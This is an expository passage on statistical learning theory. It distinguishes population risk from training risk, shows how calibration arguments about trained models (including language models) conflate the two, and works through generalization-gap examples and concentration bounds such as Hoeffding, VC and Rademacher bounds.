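# Population Risk and Training Risk in Arguments about Which Model a Learning Procedure Returns

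## The two risks and the argument that runs them together

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a model fitted to a finite set of examples does on other examples. A model's population risk is its expected loss on a fresh example, which nobody can compute because that would take complete knowledge of where the examples come from. Its training risk is its average loss on the examples in its training set, which anyone with the data can compute. The two are often close, and people call both "the loss". This does little harm until someone argues from how training works to what a trained model must be like. The argument can then combine a theorem about population risk with an observation about training risk as if both were about the same quantity, and so seem to prove a conclusion that doesn't follow.

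### Definitions

Examples are pairs (x, y), such as a photograph and its label, or a question and its answer. The data distribution D gives the probability of every possible pair. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes it as a generator that produces x and a "supervisor" that responds with y, both according to fixed but unknown probabilities. Independent sampling means that each of the n training examples is drawn from D without influence from the others. A model f maps x to a prediction, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is on one example. A model class F is a set of candidate models, such as all the functions one neural network can compute as its weights vary. A learning procedure is a rule, possibly random, that takes a training sample and returns a model.

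With that in place:

- Population risk is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the expectation runs over a fresh pair from D.
- Training risk, or empirical risk, is R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the sum runs over the n training examples.
- The generalization gap is R(f) − R̂(f), both terms for the same model.

The aim of learning is a low R, but R depends on D, and all the learner has of D is the training set. Vapnik's answer is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which replaces R with R̂ and returns the model in F with the lowest training risk. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM, and language models do maximum likelihood in pretraining when they minimize cross-entropy. Vapnik presents ERM as assuming that the model with the lowest R̂ will have an R close to the lowest possible. He warns that with a small sample and a rich class, even zero training error does not guarantee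 a low error rate. He also reports that pure ERM was not the best policy on a US Postal Service database of digits with 9,709 training examples. A neural network trained to minimize training risk made 5.1% errors on prediction, while the same architecture made 4.1% and 3.95% with methods that traded some fit to the sample for a more restricted class.

The framework goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow in the 1960s. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) traces the true beginnings of the field to their three-page 1968 paper, where they already held that learning algorithms need a law of large numbers covering many events at once. They gave a longer treatment in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

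Why would one law of large numbers not do? For a model that someone picked before seeing the sample, it does. Each term of R̂(f) then has mean R(f), so the expected gap is zero. Training breaks this. Let f* be the model in F with the lowest population risk and f̂ the model that ERM returns. By construction R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*), and f* does not depend on the sample, so averaging over samples gives

E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) ≤ E[R(f̂)].

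On average, the training risk of the ERM model f̂ understates its population risk, because the procedure picks f̂ for its low loss on these n examples, and that loss is low partly by chance.

### The argument

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) try to explain why language models are so often calibrated straight after pretraining, meaning that answers they give with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model were 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting probability away from its favoured answers on those questions would lower its test loss (the loss on held-out examples, which estimates R). They argue that pretraining should not miss such "easy wins". Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) reasoned the same way about neural networks in general in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield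 Calibration?*, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) do so in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a step towards a claim about hallucination.

An invented forecaster makes the structure easier to see. It makes claims, attaches 70% to every one of them, and is right 60% of the time. Score it by squared loss, which is (1 − q)² for a correct claim made at confidence q and q² for a wrong one. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25. Had it attached 60% instead, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. "Replace 70% by 60%" is a perturbation: a specified change to a model whose effect on risk we can compute. The argument then goes:

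1. A model with flaw X has an available perturbation that lowers the risk.
2. The learning procedure returns a model whose risk no available perturbation lowers.
3. So the returned model lacks flaw X.

This is valid as long as "risk" means the same thing in both premises. It usually doesn't. The 0.6 in the calculation is a frequency under D, so premise 1 is a fact about R, and the general theorems linking calibration to perturbations likewise take their expectations over D. Premise 2 is a claim about what training achieves, and training works on R̂. An optimizer computes losses and gradients on the sample. Whatever it has ceased to be able to improve, it is R̂ that it has ceased to be able to improve. (Training that never repeats an example is a partial exception, and a later section deals with it.)

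The conclusion no longer follows once each premise uses the correct symbol, R̂ for training risk or R for population risk. For example, a forecaster might be right on 70% of its training claims but only 60% of all claims. If the available perturbations change only its stated confidence, and none of them lowers R̂, then the forecaster states 70% confidence. Stating 60% would lower R, so the forecaster is overconfident.

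One could write R̂ throughout. The premises are then fine, but the conclusion is only that the forecaster is calibrated on its training examples, which is not what anyone wanted to know. One could write R throughout, at the price of assuming that the procedure has exhausted the improvements in a quantity it never observes. What the argument needs is a further premise to join the two:

- For every available perturbation, the change it makes in R differs by at most ε from the change it makes in R̂.

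Together with the R̂ version of premise 2, the joining premise implies that no available perturbation lowers R by more than ε. The conclusion is now weaker as well as conditional. Under squared loss, if a forecaster overstates every confidence by g, correcting the overstatement would lower R by g² (0.1² = 0.01 in the example), so the joining premise allows an overstatement of up to √ε. With ε = 0.0025, the forecaster might still be five percentage points overconfident.

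The joining premise depends on the difference between the two models' generalization gaps, because the change in R minus the change in R̂ equals the perturbed model's gap minus the returned model's gap. A large gap is harmless if both models have it, but a small gap for the returned model is not enough, since the perturbed model's gap may differ.

Błasiok and colleagues are the most explicit about the difference between training risk and population risk. For their theorems, they set generalization aside and assume that the procedure minimizes loss directly on the population. For real networks, they say that one should expect local optimality for training loss, while calibration requires it for test loss, but that optimizing one effectively optimizes the other on massive datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues define local loss optimality (no perturbation in a stated family lowers the risk) as a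 property of the expected loss over a distribution, and prove that it is equivalent to calibration for a suitable family. They call the step from pretraining to local loss optimality an informal assumption and partly support it with a theorem about ERM. Kalai and colleagues define the loss as an expectation over the distribution that training text comes from. They show that miscalibration at one threshold equals the slope of that loss under a simple rescaling of probabilities, and conclude that local optimization should make it small. That passage does not address the sample, but their lower bound on errors does not depend on it, because the bound includes miscalibration as an explicit term.

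### The best model and the model one gets

Part of the trouble is that "the trained model" can suggest three different models. The model f* has the lowest population risk in the class, and f̂ has the lowest training risk. The third, f_A, is the model that an optimizer returns after a finite number of steps, and it need not be either of the others.

For the forecaster, assume that the class contains every restatement of its confidences. Then f* is calibrated in the population, and f̂ matches the frequencies in the sample. About f_A nothing follows yet. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, keep the three apart by giving each source of error its own name. Approximation error is the distance from R(f*) to the lowest risk any predictor could have. Statistical error, S, is the largest difference between R and R̂ anywhere in the class. Optimization error, O, is the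 amount by which R̂(f_A) exceeds the lowest training risk in the class. A short chain connects them:

R(f_A) ≤ R̂(f_A) + S ≤ R̂(f*) + O + S ≤ R(f*) + O + 2S.

The outer steps each swap one risk for the other, which adds S to the bound each time, and the middle step uses the fact that the training risk of f_A is within O of the best. Jiao and colleagues point out that many analyses set O to zero. Those analyses prove results about f̂ that people then repeat about f_A. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) included approximate optimization in the theory and found that it changes the tradeoffs when the learning problem is large. Papers also differ on what "optimization error" means. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) measures it in R, while Jiao and colleagues measure it in R̂.

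Premise 2 is weaker than the claim that O is small. If O is small, no perturbation that stays inside the class can lower R̂ by much. But a model may be far from the best in its class even when no perturbation on a short list would improve it much. Nakkiran and colleagues count this weakness in their assumption's favour, with some justification. The premise does, however, depend on which perturbations are "available". Błasiok and colleagues note that a deep network can absorb a simple correction to its outputs by adding a few layers, whereas logistic regression cannot.

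### What a perturbation may depend on

Anyone could write down the perturbation "multiply every stated confidence by 0.9" before the data exist. The perturbations of Nakkiran and colleagues depend on the model. Each takes the prompt and the model's output distribution, finds the model's most probable answer, and raises or lowers the probability of every string expressing that answer by an amount that depends on the model's confidence in it. The rule is fixed, but its effect varies from model to model. Because training produces the model from the sample, the perturbed model also depends on the sample.

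Other perturbations depend directly on the sample. For example, one could calculate how often the forecaster was right in training at each stated confidence, and replace the stated confidences with those frequencies. Practitioners often make a similar correction with a simple function, but they fit it on held-out data.

These differences determine which law of large numbers applies. If both the original and the perturbed model were fixed before sampling, the ordinary law is enough to extend the comparison from R̂ to R. Vapnik and Chervonenkis start from the observation that the ordinary law is not enough for judging a whole class of events from one sample, and that such judgments can fail in very simple cases. One class they consider consists of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. For any n sample points, this class includes a union of tiny intervals around them. The union contains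 the entire sample, so its relative frequency is 1, but under a uniform distribution its probability can be arbitrarily small. The relative frequency of any single set fixed in advance converges to its probability, but this need not hold when the set is chosen to fit the sample.

For premise 1, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a miscalibrated model is improvable by using a perturbation that replaces each stated probability with the true frequency of the outcome among cases where the model states it. Choosing that perturbation requires knowledge of D, and someone with only the sample would use the sample frequency instead. This does not invalidate the argument, because we only need to know that the perturbation belongs to the family premise 2 covers, not which member it is. But premise 2 and the joining premise must then hold for the whole family at once, so it is not enough to check them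 for the one perturbation that looked best on the sample.

### New data from another source

So far a fresh example has meant another draw from D. In use, a model often meets data from some other distribution D′, with its own risk R′. The difference between performance in use and in training then has two parts:

R′(f) − R̂(f) = [R′(f) − R(f)] + [R(f) − R̂(f)].

The first bracket is the effect of distribution shift, and the second is the generalization gap. A larger sample from D tends to shrink the gap but need not reduce the effect of the shift.

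The two are easy to confuse because both show up as a model doing worse on new data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examines a related question, why image classifiers lose accuracy on new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One possible cause was that researchers had tuned models against the same test sets for a decade. If that were the main cause, later models should have gained little on the new data. Instead, their advantage over earlier models was larger on the new data than on the old test sets, which the study takes as evidence that the drop came mostly from a difference between the old and new distributions. The inference is indirect, but it draws on many models, and a single model could not have separated the causes.

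Arguments about language models often have to account for this second distance as well. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate source of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text. Nakkiran and colleagues test calibration on trivia and mathematics questions, while pretraining draws on a far broader mixture, and they acknowledge that their theory strictly covers only the training distribution. They suggest treating each test set as part of the pretraining mixture and enlarging the family of perturbations, so that a correction may apply to trivia questions alone, for example. Local loss optimality on the mixture then gives calibration on each part. But the larger family makes this optimality harder to achieve in training, and the joining premise has to cover more perturbations.

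## How one change can lower one risk and raise the other

Someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets seven heads. A model of the next toss is a single number q, its stated probability of heads. Log loss is −ln q if the coin lands heads and −ln(1 − q) if it lands tails, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The two risks are then

R̂(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) and R(q) = −0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q).

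Training risk is lowest at q = 0.7 and population risk at q = 0.5. Moving q from 0.7 to 0.6 raises training risk from about 0.611 to 0.632 and lowers population risk from about 0.780 to 0.714.

The model q = 0.7 meets the R̂ version of premise 2, since no other q has a lower training risk. It is still miscalibrated, because it gives heads a probability of 70% and heads comes up half the time. A fair coin gives a split of 7–3 or more uneven in about a third of ten-toss samples. In three samples out of four the split isn't 5–5, and a small step from the observed frequency towards 0.5 then always raises R̂ and lowers R.

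The ten tosses do not reveal which way to step, though. Suppose the coin in fact lands heads 80% of the time and the sample is the same. Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 still raises R̂ by exactly the same amount, but now R goes up too, from 0.526 to 0.592. The change in R̂ depends only on the sample, while the change in R depends on the coin. (Overconfident neural networks can behave like the fair-coin model, and temperature scaling, which softens all their probabilities by one common factor, then works like the step to 0.6. A later section covers both.)

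### The change in the gap

Write G for the generalization gap and Δ for the effect of replacing one model by another. Then

ΔR = ΔR̂ + ΔG.

For the fair coin, the training risk R̂ rises by 0.0216 and the gap (population risk minus training risk) falls by 0.0884, so the population risk changes by 0.0216 − 0.0884 = −0.0668. The two risks move in opposite directions exactly when the gap changes in the opposite direction to R̂ and by a larger amount.

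In the coin example the gap has a simple form:

G(q) = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(q / (1 − q)).

The gap between the two risks is the sample's surplus of heads times the model's log-odds of heads. If the model gives the overrepresented side a probability above one half, raising that probability widens the gap, and lowering it toward one half narrows the gap.

The general pattern is easiest to follow with one parameter θ and two parabolas of equal curvature c. Let R have its minimum at θ* and R̂ at θ̂. For a step from a to b with midpoint m = (a + b)/2, expanding the squares gives

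ΔR = c(b − a)(m − θ*) and ΔR̂ = c(b − a)(m − θ̂).

A step changes the two risks in opposite directions exactly when its midpoint lies strictly between their minimizers. For squared loss on the coin, the minimizers are θ* = 0.5 and θ̂ = 0.7. The step from 0.7 to 0.6 has its midpoint at 0.65, and it raises R̂ from 0.21 to 0.22 while lowering R from 0.29 to 0.26. A step from 0.9 to 0.8 has its midpoint outside the interval, and it lowers both risks. Training risk therefore penalizes a flaw that is large compared with the distance between the minimizers, but it may not penalize a small one.

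Subtracting the two formulas gives ΔG = c(b − a)(θ̂ − θ*), which is proportional to the length of the step. A step of length δ from the training minimum θ̂ raises R̂ by only cδ²/2. So for a short enough step from θ̂, the change in the gap is much larger than the change in R̂ and determines the sign of ΔR. This is a difficulty for the argument about perturbations, which concerns small changes to a trained model, because R̂ is least informative about R for those changes.

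Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, point out that sampling can give R̂ many shallow local minima even where R is smooth and well behaved. At such a minimum every small change raises R̂, though some small change may well lower R. To address this, they run a noisy form of gradient descent on a smoothed R̂, which replaces the value at each point with an average over its neighbourhood. They prove that this finds an approximate local minimum of R as long as R̂ and R are close enough everywhere. The largest gap allowed is inversely proportional to the number of parameters, and they show that no method using a polynomial number of evaluations of R̂ can do much better.

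The minima do correspond under some conditions. Li, Tang and Wakin (2019), in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*, assume that the two risks have nearly the same slopes and curvatures throughout a region, and that wherever R is nearly flat, its lowest curvature is at least η away from zero. Each local minimum of R then has one counterpart in R̂, and the distance between them is at most a constant times ε/η, where ε is the allowed difference in slope. The parabolas follow the same rule, since the distance between their minimizers is the difference in slope divided by the curvature. More data reduces ε and typically does not change η, so the minima move closer together, though they need not coincide at any finite sample size.

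### The change from f̂ to f*

One change makes the risks disagree in almost every learning problem, namely replacing the ERM model f̂ by the best model in the class, f*. In every sample this cannot lower R̂, because f̂ minimizes it, and cannot raise R, because f* minimizes that. On average over samples, this is the inequality from the previous section:

E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) ≤ E[R(f̂)].

For ten tosses of a fair coin under squared loss, the ERM model's expected training risk is 0.225, the lowest possible population risk is 0.25, and the ERM model's expected population risk is 0.275. Under log loss, the first two are 0.640 and 0.693, and the third is infinite. This is because all ten tosses agree with probability 1/512, and the ERM model then gives the other outcome probability zero, which makes its expected loss on the next toss infinite.

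Operations researchers know the left-hand inequality well because they often minimize a sample average in place of an expectation they cannot compute. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) attributes the optimism to the fact that the minimizer has to hedge only against the outcomes in the sample, not everything that could happen. In its numerical experiments, the bias often shrank slowly and could still matter at large sample sizes. *Validating Sample Average Approximation Solutions with Negatively Dependent Batches* (2014) describes a practical use of the inequality: solving the problem on several separate batches of data and averaging the minimum values to estimate a lower bound on the true minimum.

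### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a change people make in practice, unlike replacing f̂ with f*, which is impossible because f* is unknown. Suppose each example is a vector z in ten dimensions with unknown mean μ, and the loss of an estimate θ is the squared distance ‖z − θ‖². ERM returns the sample mean z̄. Let its total sampling variance E‖z̄ − μ‖² be 1 and the squared length ‖μ‖² be 4. Shrinkage multiplies z̄ by a factor s.

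The excess population risk is the amount by which R exceeds its minimum, here ‖sz̄ − μ‖². On average it equals

s² × 1 + (1 − s)² × 4.

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinkage reduces, and the second is the bias that shrinkage introduces. The total is 1.00 at s = 1 and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 at s = 0.8, the best factor. Training risk rises by (1 − s)²‖z̄‖², and since ‖z̄‖² averages 4 + 1 = 5, the average rise at s = 0.8 is 0.04 × 5 = 0.20. Population risk falls by the same amount, so the gap between the two risks falls by 0.40 on average.

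Shrinking z̄ raises training risk in every sample in which z̄ is not zero, but it lowers population risk only on average. In a sample where z̄ is short compared with μ, shrinking it makes the estimate worse. But z̄ is usually longer than μ, because the sampling noise adds to its squared length.

Choosing the factor 0.8 required knowing ‖μ‖², which the learner does not know. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Stein (1956) showed how to do without it in three or more dimensions. For normally distributed data with known variance, he constructed an estimator with lower expected squared error than the sample mean, whatever the true mean is. No such estimator exists in one or two dimensions. Stein's informal explanation is that the observed vector tends to be longer than the true mean. In his large-dimension approximation, the best factor is ρ²/(1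 + ρ²), where ρ² is the squared length of the mean divided by the total variance. This equals 0.8 when ρ² = 4. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, then gave an explicit estimator that chooses the factor from the length of the observed vector, and a formula for its exact risk. For the ten-dimensional example with normal noise, the formula gives a risk of about 0.86. Most of the possible gain is therefore available without knowing μ, although all of these estimators have a higher training risk than the sample mean.

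Stein added that reducing the total error may increase the error in some coordinate. If the whole length of μ lies along the first axis, multiplying the estimate by 0.8 raises the expected squared error of the first coordinate from 0.10 to 0.224, while the combined error of the other nine falls from 0.90 to 0.576. Population risk is also an average, so a change that lowers it can still make a model worse on a particular kind of example.

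A similar result holds for regression. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals, which makes it ERM for linear models. Ridge regression adds a constant k > 0 to the diagonal of the matrix XᵀX in the least-squares formula, which shortens the coefficient vector. (If XᵀX is the identity, k = 0.25 multiplies every coefficient by 0.8.) Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proved that some k > 0 always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares does. As k increases from zero, the variance of the coefficients falls at a nonzero rate from the start, while the squared bias has an initial slope of zero. A small enough k therefore removes more variance than it adds squared bias. Their formulas also show that the sum of squared residuals rises by k² times a positive quantity.

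The theorem concerns error in the coefficients, which equals excess population risk when the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero and unit variance. Otherwise, the two measures weight the coefficient errors differently. The theorem also guarantees only that a good k exists. How large k can safely be depends on the unknown coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard concede that choosing k requires some assumption about the size of those coefficients, but they think practitioners can usually supply one.

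### Efron's formula for the optimism of training error

In each of these examples the perturbation makes the model depend less on the particular sample. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, made the connection exact. He defined optimism as true error minus training error, where true error means the expected error on new labels at the same inputs as in training. For squared loss his theorem reads

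expected optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction at the i-th training input. The covariance measures how far a label pulls its own prediction towards itself. If the labels had no influence on the predictions, training error would be an unbiased estimate of true error. As Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, note, the formula assumes nothing about how the procedure works, and the proof is a few lines of algebra.

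For the ten-dimensional mean, the formula gives an expected gap of 2s when the covariances are summed over coordinates. The gap is 2.0 for the sample mean and 1.6 when the sample mean is multiplied by 0.8, which accounts for the fall of 0.40. For least squares with p coefficients and noise variance σ², the formula gives 2σ²p/n. Efron's theorem also covers log loss, where the stated log-odds replace the prediction and the factor 2 disappears. In the coin example, the gap was the surplus of heads times the log-odds, and the theorem gives the average of that gap.

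Efron tried his method on a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A two-parameter logistic regression, predicting success from distance, got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, and he estimated that this error rate was only 0.012 below the true error rate. When he fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong and the estimated gap was 0.066. In a simulation with 20 data points per trial, the average training error was 0.254 and the average true error was 0.342.

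The formula has two limits in arguments about a particular trained model. First, it gives an average over samples, which Efron stresses is different from the optimism of one fitted model. In his simulation, the estimate of expected optimism had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism, so it tended to be largest in the trials where the training error was least misleading. Second, the covariance must count every way the labels influence the model. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) points out that using the labels to help choose a setting, such as the number of variables, adds to the optimism. Selecting a perturbation by looking at the sample also adds to it.

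### Changes away from the training inputs

Efron's true error keeps the training inputs and redraws only the labels, whereas population risk redraws both. His later survey, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), reports that for least squares with normally distributed data, redrawing both changes the factor 2 in 2σ²p/n to 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). The new factor is 2.03 with p = 2 coefficients and n = 100 examples, and 3.2 with p = 10 and n = 20.

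With very flexible models, population risk can rise while training risk stays the same. An interpolator is a model that reproduces every training label exactly, noise included, so its training risk is zero. Patil and colleagues show that every interpolator has the same expected optimism under Efron's definition, 2σ², because each prediction equals its label. Some interpolators are smooth between the training inputs and predict well there, while others oscillate sharply. Changing from a smooth interpolator to an oscillating one leaves R̂ at zero and can raise R by any amount.

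The same thing happens in simpler models. Suppose one question makes up 10% of the data distribution but by chance never appears in the training set, and that the answer to it is "yes" 80% of the time. A model gives "yes" 50%. Changing its answer to 80% on this question alone lowers its population risk under squared loss by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. Changing it to 20% raises population risk by 0.1 × (0.6² − 0.3²) = 0.027. Neither change affects R̂ at all. A procedure that has exhausted every improvement in training risk may therefore return any of the three models, and which of them it does return depends on something other than the training risk. (A language model that memorizes its training text, which comes up in a later section, is an extreme case.)

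Such omissions are rarer in a large sample, but they can still happen. A sample of a thousand independent examples has about a 37% chance of missing a region of probability 0.001. When inputs are continuous, as with photographs, a new input almost never matches a training input exactly, so nearly all of a model's behaviour is on inputs outside the sample.

Training can still constrain a model's behaviour on unseen questions. Each parameter of a neural network affects its outputs on many inputs, so a change that improves its answers to unseen questions will usually alter its answers to seen ones. Most of the perturbations in calibration arguments are also broad. "Lower every confidence above 90%" applies to both training examples and fresh examples, so its effect on R̂ is some evidence of its effect on R. The constraint is weakest for flaws that show only in rare circumstances, because the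 perturbation that would remove such a flaw may not change the model's output on any training example.

A change can raise or lower training risk, and in either case it can raise or lower population risk. The coin in the table is the fair one that landed heads seven times in ten, with log loss as the measure of error, and the unseen question is the one described above.

| | R falls | R stays the same | R rises |
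|---|---|---|---|
| **R̂ falls** | Coin: 0.9 to 0.8 | Coin: 0.3 to 0.7 | Coin: 0.5 to 0.7 |
| **R̂ stays the same** | Unseen question: 50% to 80% | Reordering a network's hidden units, which changes no output | Unseen question: 50% to 20% |
| **R̂ rises** | Coin: 0.7 to 0.6 | Coin: 0.7 to 0.3 | Coin: 0.5 to 0.4 |

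## How concentration carries a claim from the sample to the population

Proofs of the joining premise, that a perturbation changes R and R̂ by nearly the same amount, usually use a concentration inequality. Such an inequality bounds the probability that a sample average lies far from its expectation. For a fixed model f, R̂(f) is a sample average and R(f) is its expectation.

### A model fixed before the data

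Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, that the n examples are independent draws from D, and that someone chose f without looking at them. Hoeffding's inequality then states that for any ε > 0

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure one will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the width is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the two risks lie within about 0.014 of each other. Halving the width takes four times as much data. If only one direction matters, such as R̂ not understating R by much, then 2/δ becomes 1/δ and the width is 0.012. Seldin (2025) stresses in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the probability concerns the sample. R(f) is a fixed number, and at most one sample in twenty gives a misleading R̂(f).

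The proof shows where the inequality uses independence and bounded losses. Let Zᵢ be the loss on example i minus R(f), and let λ > 0. The sum of the Zᵢ is at least nε exactly when e^(λΣZᵢ) is at least e^(λnε). Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by the expectation of e^(λΣZᵢ) divided by e^(λnε). Since the examples are independent, this expectation is a product of n expectations, and each is at most e^(λ²/8) because the losses span an interval of length 1. The bound is therefore e^(n(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same steps applied to −Zᵢ give the same bound for deviations in the other direction, so the two-sided bound is 2e^(−2nε²).

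Without independence, the conclusion can fail however large n is. If someone tosses a fair coin once and writes the result down n times, the average is 0 or 1, while the expectation is ½. The error also depends on the range of the losses. If they span an interval of length B, ε is multiplied by B. Log loss has no upper limit, but if a model never gives any outcome a probability below one in a million, its log loss is at most 13.8 nats, and the 0.014 becomes 0.19.

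### A model chosen from the sample

Training violates the remaining assumption, that f was chosen without looking at the data. Suppose 1,000 classifiers for a two-label problem each assign labels by coin tosses made in advance, so each is right on 50% of new data. If we score them on 100 training examples and keep the best, it will typically be right on about 66% of those examples.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of these classifiers separately and, with 95% confidence, puts the score of any one of them between 36% and 64%. The actual chance that a given classifier gets 64 or more right is about 0.3%, but about three in a thousand will do so, and choosing the classifier with the best score means choosing one of those three. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once.

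The proof fails when f̂ replaces f. The learning procedure used every training example to choose f̂, so the losses of f̂ on those examples are no longer independent, and their expectation is no longer R(f̂).

The standard repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidate models, allow each a failure probability of δ/M. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, all M models satisfy

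|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

at once. This is uniform convergence, and it covers f̂ because it covers every model that f̂ could have been. For the thousand coin-tossers the width is 0.23, and the 0.16 by which the best of them beat its true accuracy is within that. With 10,000 examples, going from one model to a million widens 0.014 only to about 0.030.

Covering a million models instead of one widens the margin this little because Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially in n. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a reasonable margin of 0.022 for one model at n = 10,000, but a margin of 22 for a million models, which is useless when losses lie between 0 and 1.

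The candidate models can get unequal shares of δ. In what Seldin calls the Occam's razor bound, each model f gets a share w(f)δ, where the weights w(f) are fixed before anyone sees the sample and sum to at most 1. The one-sided width for f is then √(ln(1/(w(f)δ)) / 2n). Seldin applies this to decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no questions, using weights that fall steeply as the trees get deeper. With 10,000 examples, the width is 0.024 for trees of depth 3 and 0.19 for trees of depth 10.

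With enough models, the union bound becomes too wide to be useful, and sometimes no valid bound could be narrow. Suppose there are 2n equally likely inputs with random binary labels, and the class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of labelling them. A sample of n examples covers at most half the inputs. A model that fits the sample perfectly has an even chance of being wrong on each of the rest, so its expected error is at least a quarter. The union bound is valid here, but its width is above 0.8.

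### Infinite classes

A model with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, so the logarithm of M is infinite too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the patterns of labels a class can produce on a finite set of points. For example, classifiers in the plane whose boundary is a straight line through the origin can produce all four patterns on two points, but at most six of the eight on three points. The growth function m(n) is the largest number of patterns a class can produce on any n points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern. It is 2 for the classifiers in this example, and d for linear classifiers in d dimensions with a boundary through the origin.

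Once n exceeds the VC dimension d, a result known as Sauer's lemma shows that m(n) grows only polynomially:

m(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. The open subsets of an interval, which defeated the law of large numbers in the first section, have infinite VC dimension. A union of tiny intervals can pick out any subset of any sample.

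Counting patterns on the training sample alone isn't enough, because R depends on inputs outside it. The proof therefore imagines a second sample of n examples, called a ghost sample. If R exceeds R̂ by ε for some model, then at least half the time that model's average loss on the ghost sample exceeds R̂ by ε/2 or more. It is therefore enough to show that the two samples rarely differ by that much for any model. On the combined 2n points the class has at most m(2n) patterns. Splitting these points at random into two halves rarely gives very different averages for any one pattern, and a union bound over patterns does the rest. Seldin's version of the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

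R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(8 ln(2m(2n)/δ) / n).

For linear classifiers with ten inputs and a boundary through the origin, the added term is 0.26 at n = 10,000 and 0.033 at n = 1,000,000. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes from such bounds that a lower VC dimension gives a better guarantee for ERM and so a stronger justification for using it. The guarantee is relative to the class, however, and a class with a low VC dimension may contain no good model.

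VC dimension also ignores the data distribution, since m(n) is a maximum over all possible positions of the points. Rademacher complexity takes the distribution into account. Give each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and see how closely the losses of some model in the class can follow the signs:

𝓡 = E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)].

(For an infinite class, the maximum is a supremum.) *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the ability of a class to fit random noise. It is zero for a single fixed model, and ½ for a class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample. For the thousand coin-tossing classifiers it is about 0.16, the same as the best one's excess score. With losses in [0, 1], every model in the class satisfies

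R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2𝓡 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) has three parts. Replacing one example changes the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, keeps that gap near its expectation. Comparing the sample with a second, independent "ghost" sample then bounds this expectation by the expected largest difference between the two. Finally, swapping examples between the two samples at random introduces the random signs in 𝓡. A slightly looser version of the bound uses the complexity on the actual sample, which one can in principle compute. If the class can fit any pattern, 2𝓡 is 1 and the bound gives no information. The next section discusses this problem for large neural networks.

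### From no improvement in R̂ to no large improvement in R

Uniform convergence is enough to repair the argument about perturbations. Let f̂ be the model the procedure returns, and let T(f) be the result of applying perturbation T to a model f. Assume two things:

- No perturbation in the family lowers the training risk of f̂ by more than η.
- R and R̂ differ by at most ε for every model the procedure might return and for every perturbed version of such a model.

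Then for every T in the family

R(T(f̂)) ≥ R̂(T(f̂)) − ε ≥ R̂(f̂) − η − ε ≥ R(f̂) − η − 2ε.

The outer steps use the second assumption, once for the perturbed model and once for the returned one, and the middle step uses the first assumption. So no perturbation in the family lowers R by more than η + 2ε. (In the first section ε bounded the difference between the two changes. Here it bounds each model's own gap, so it enters twice.)

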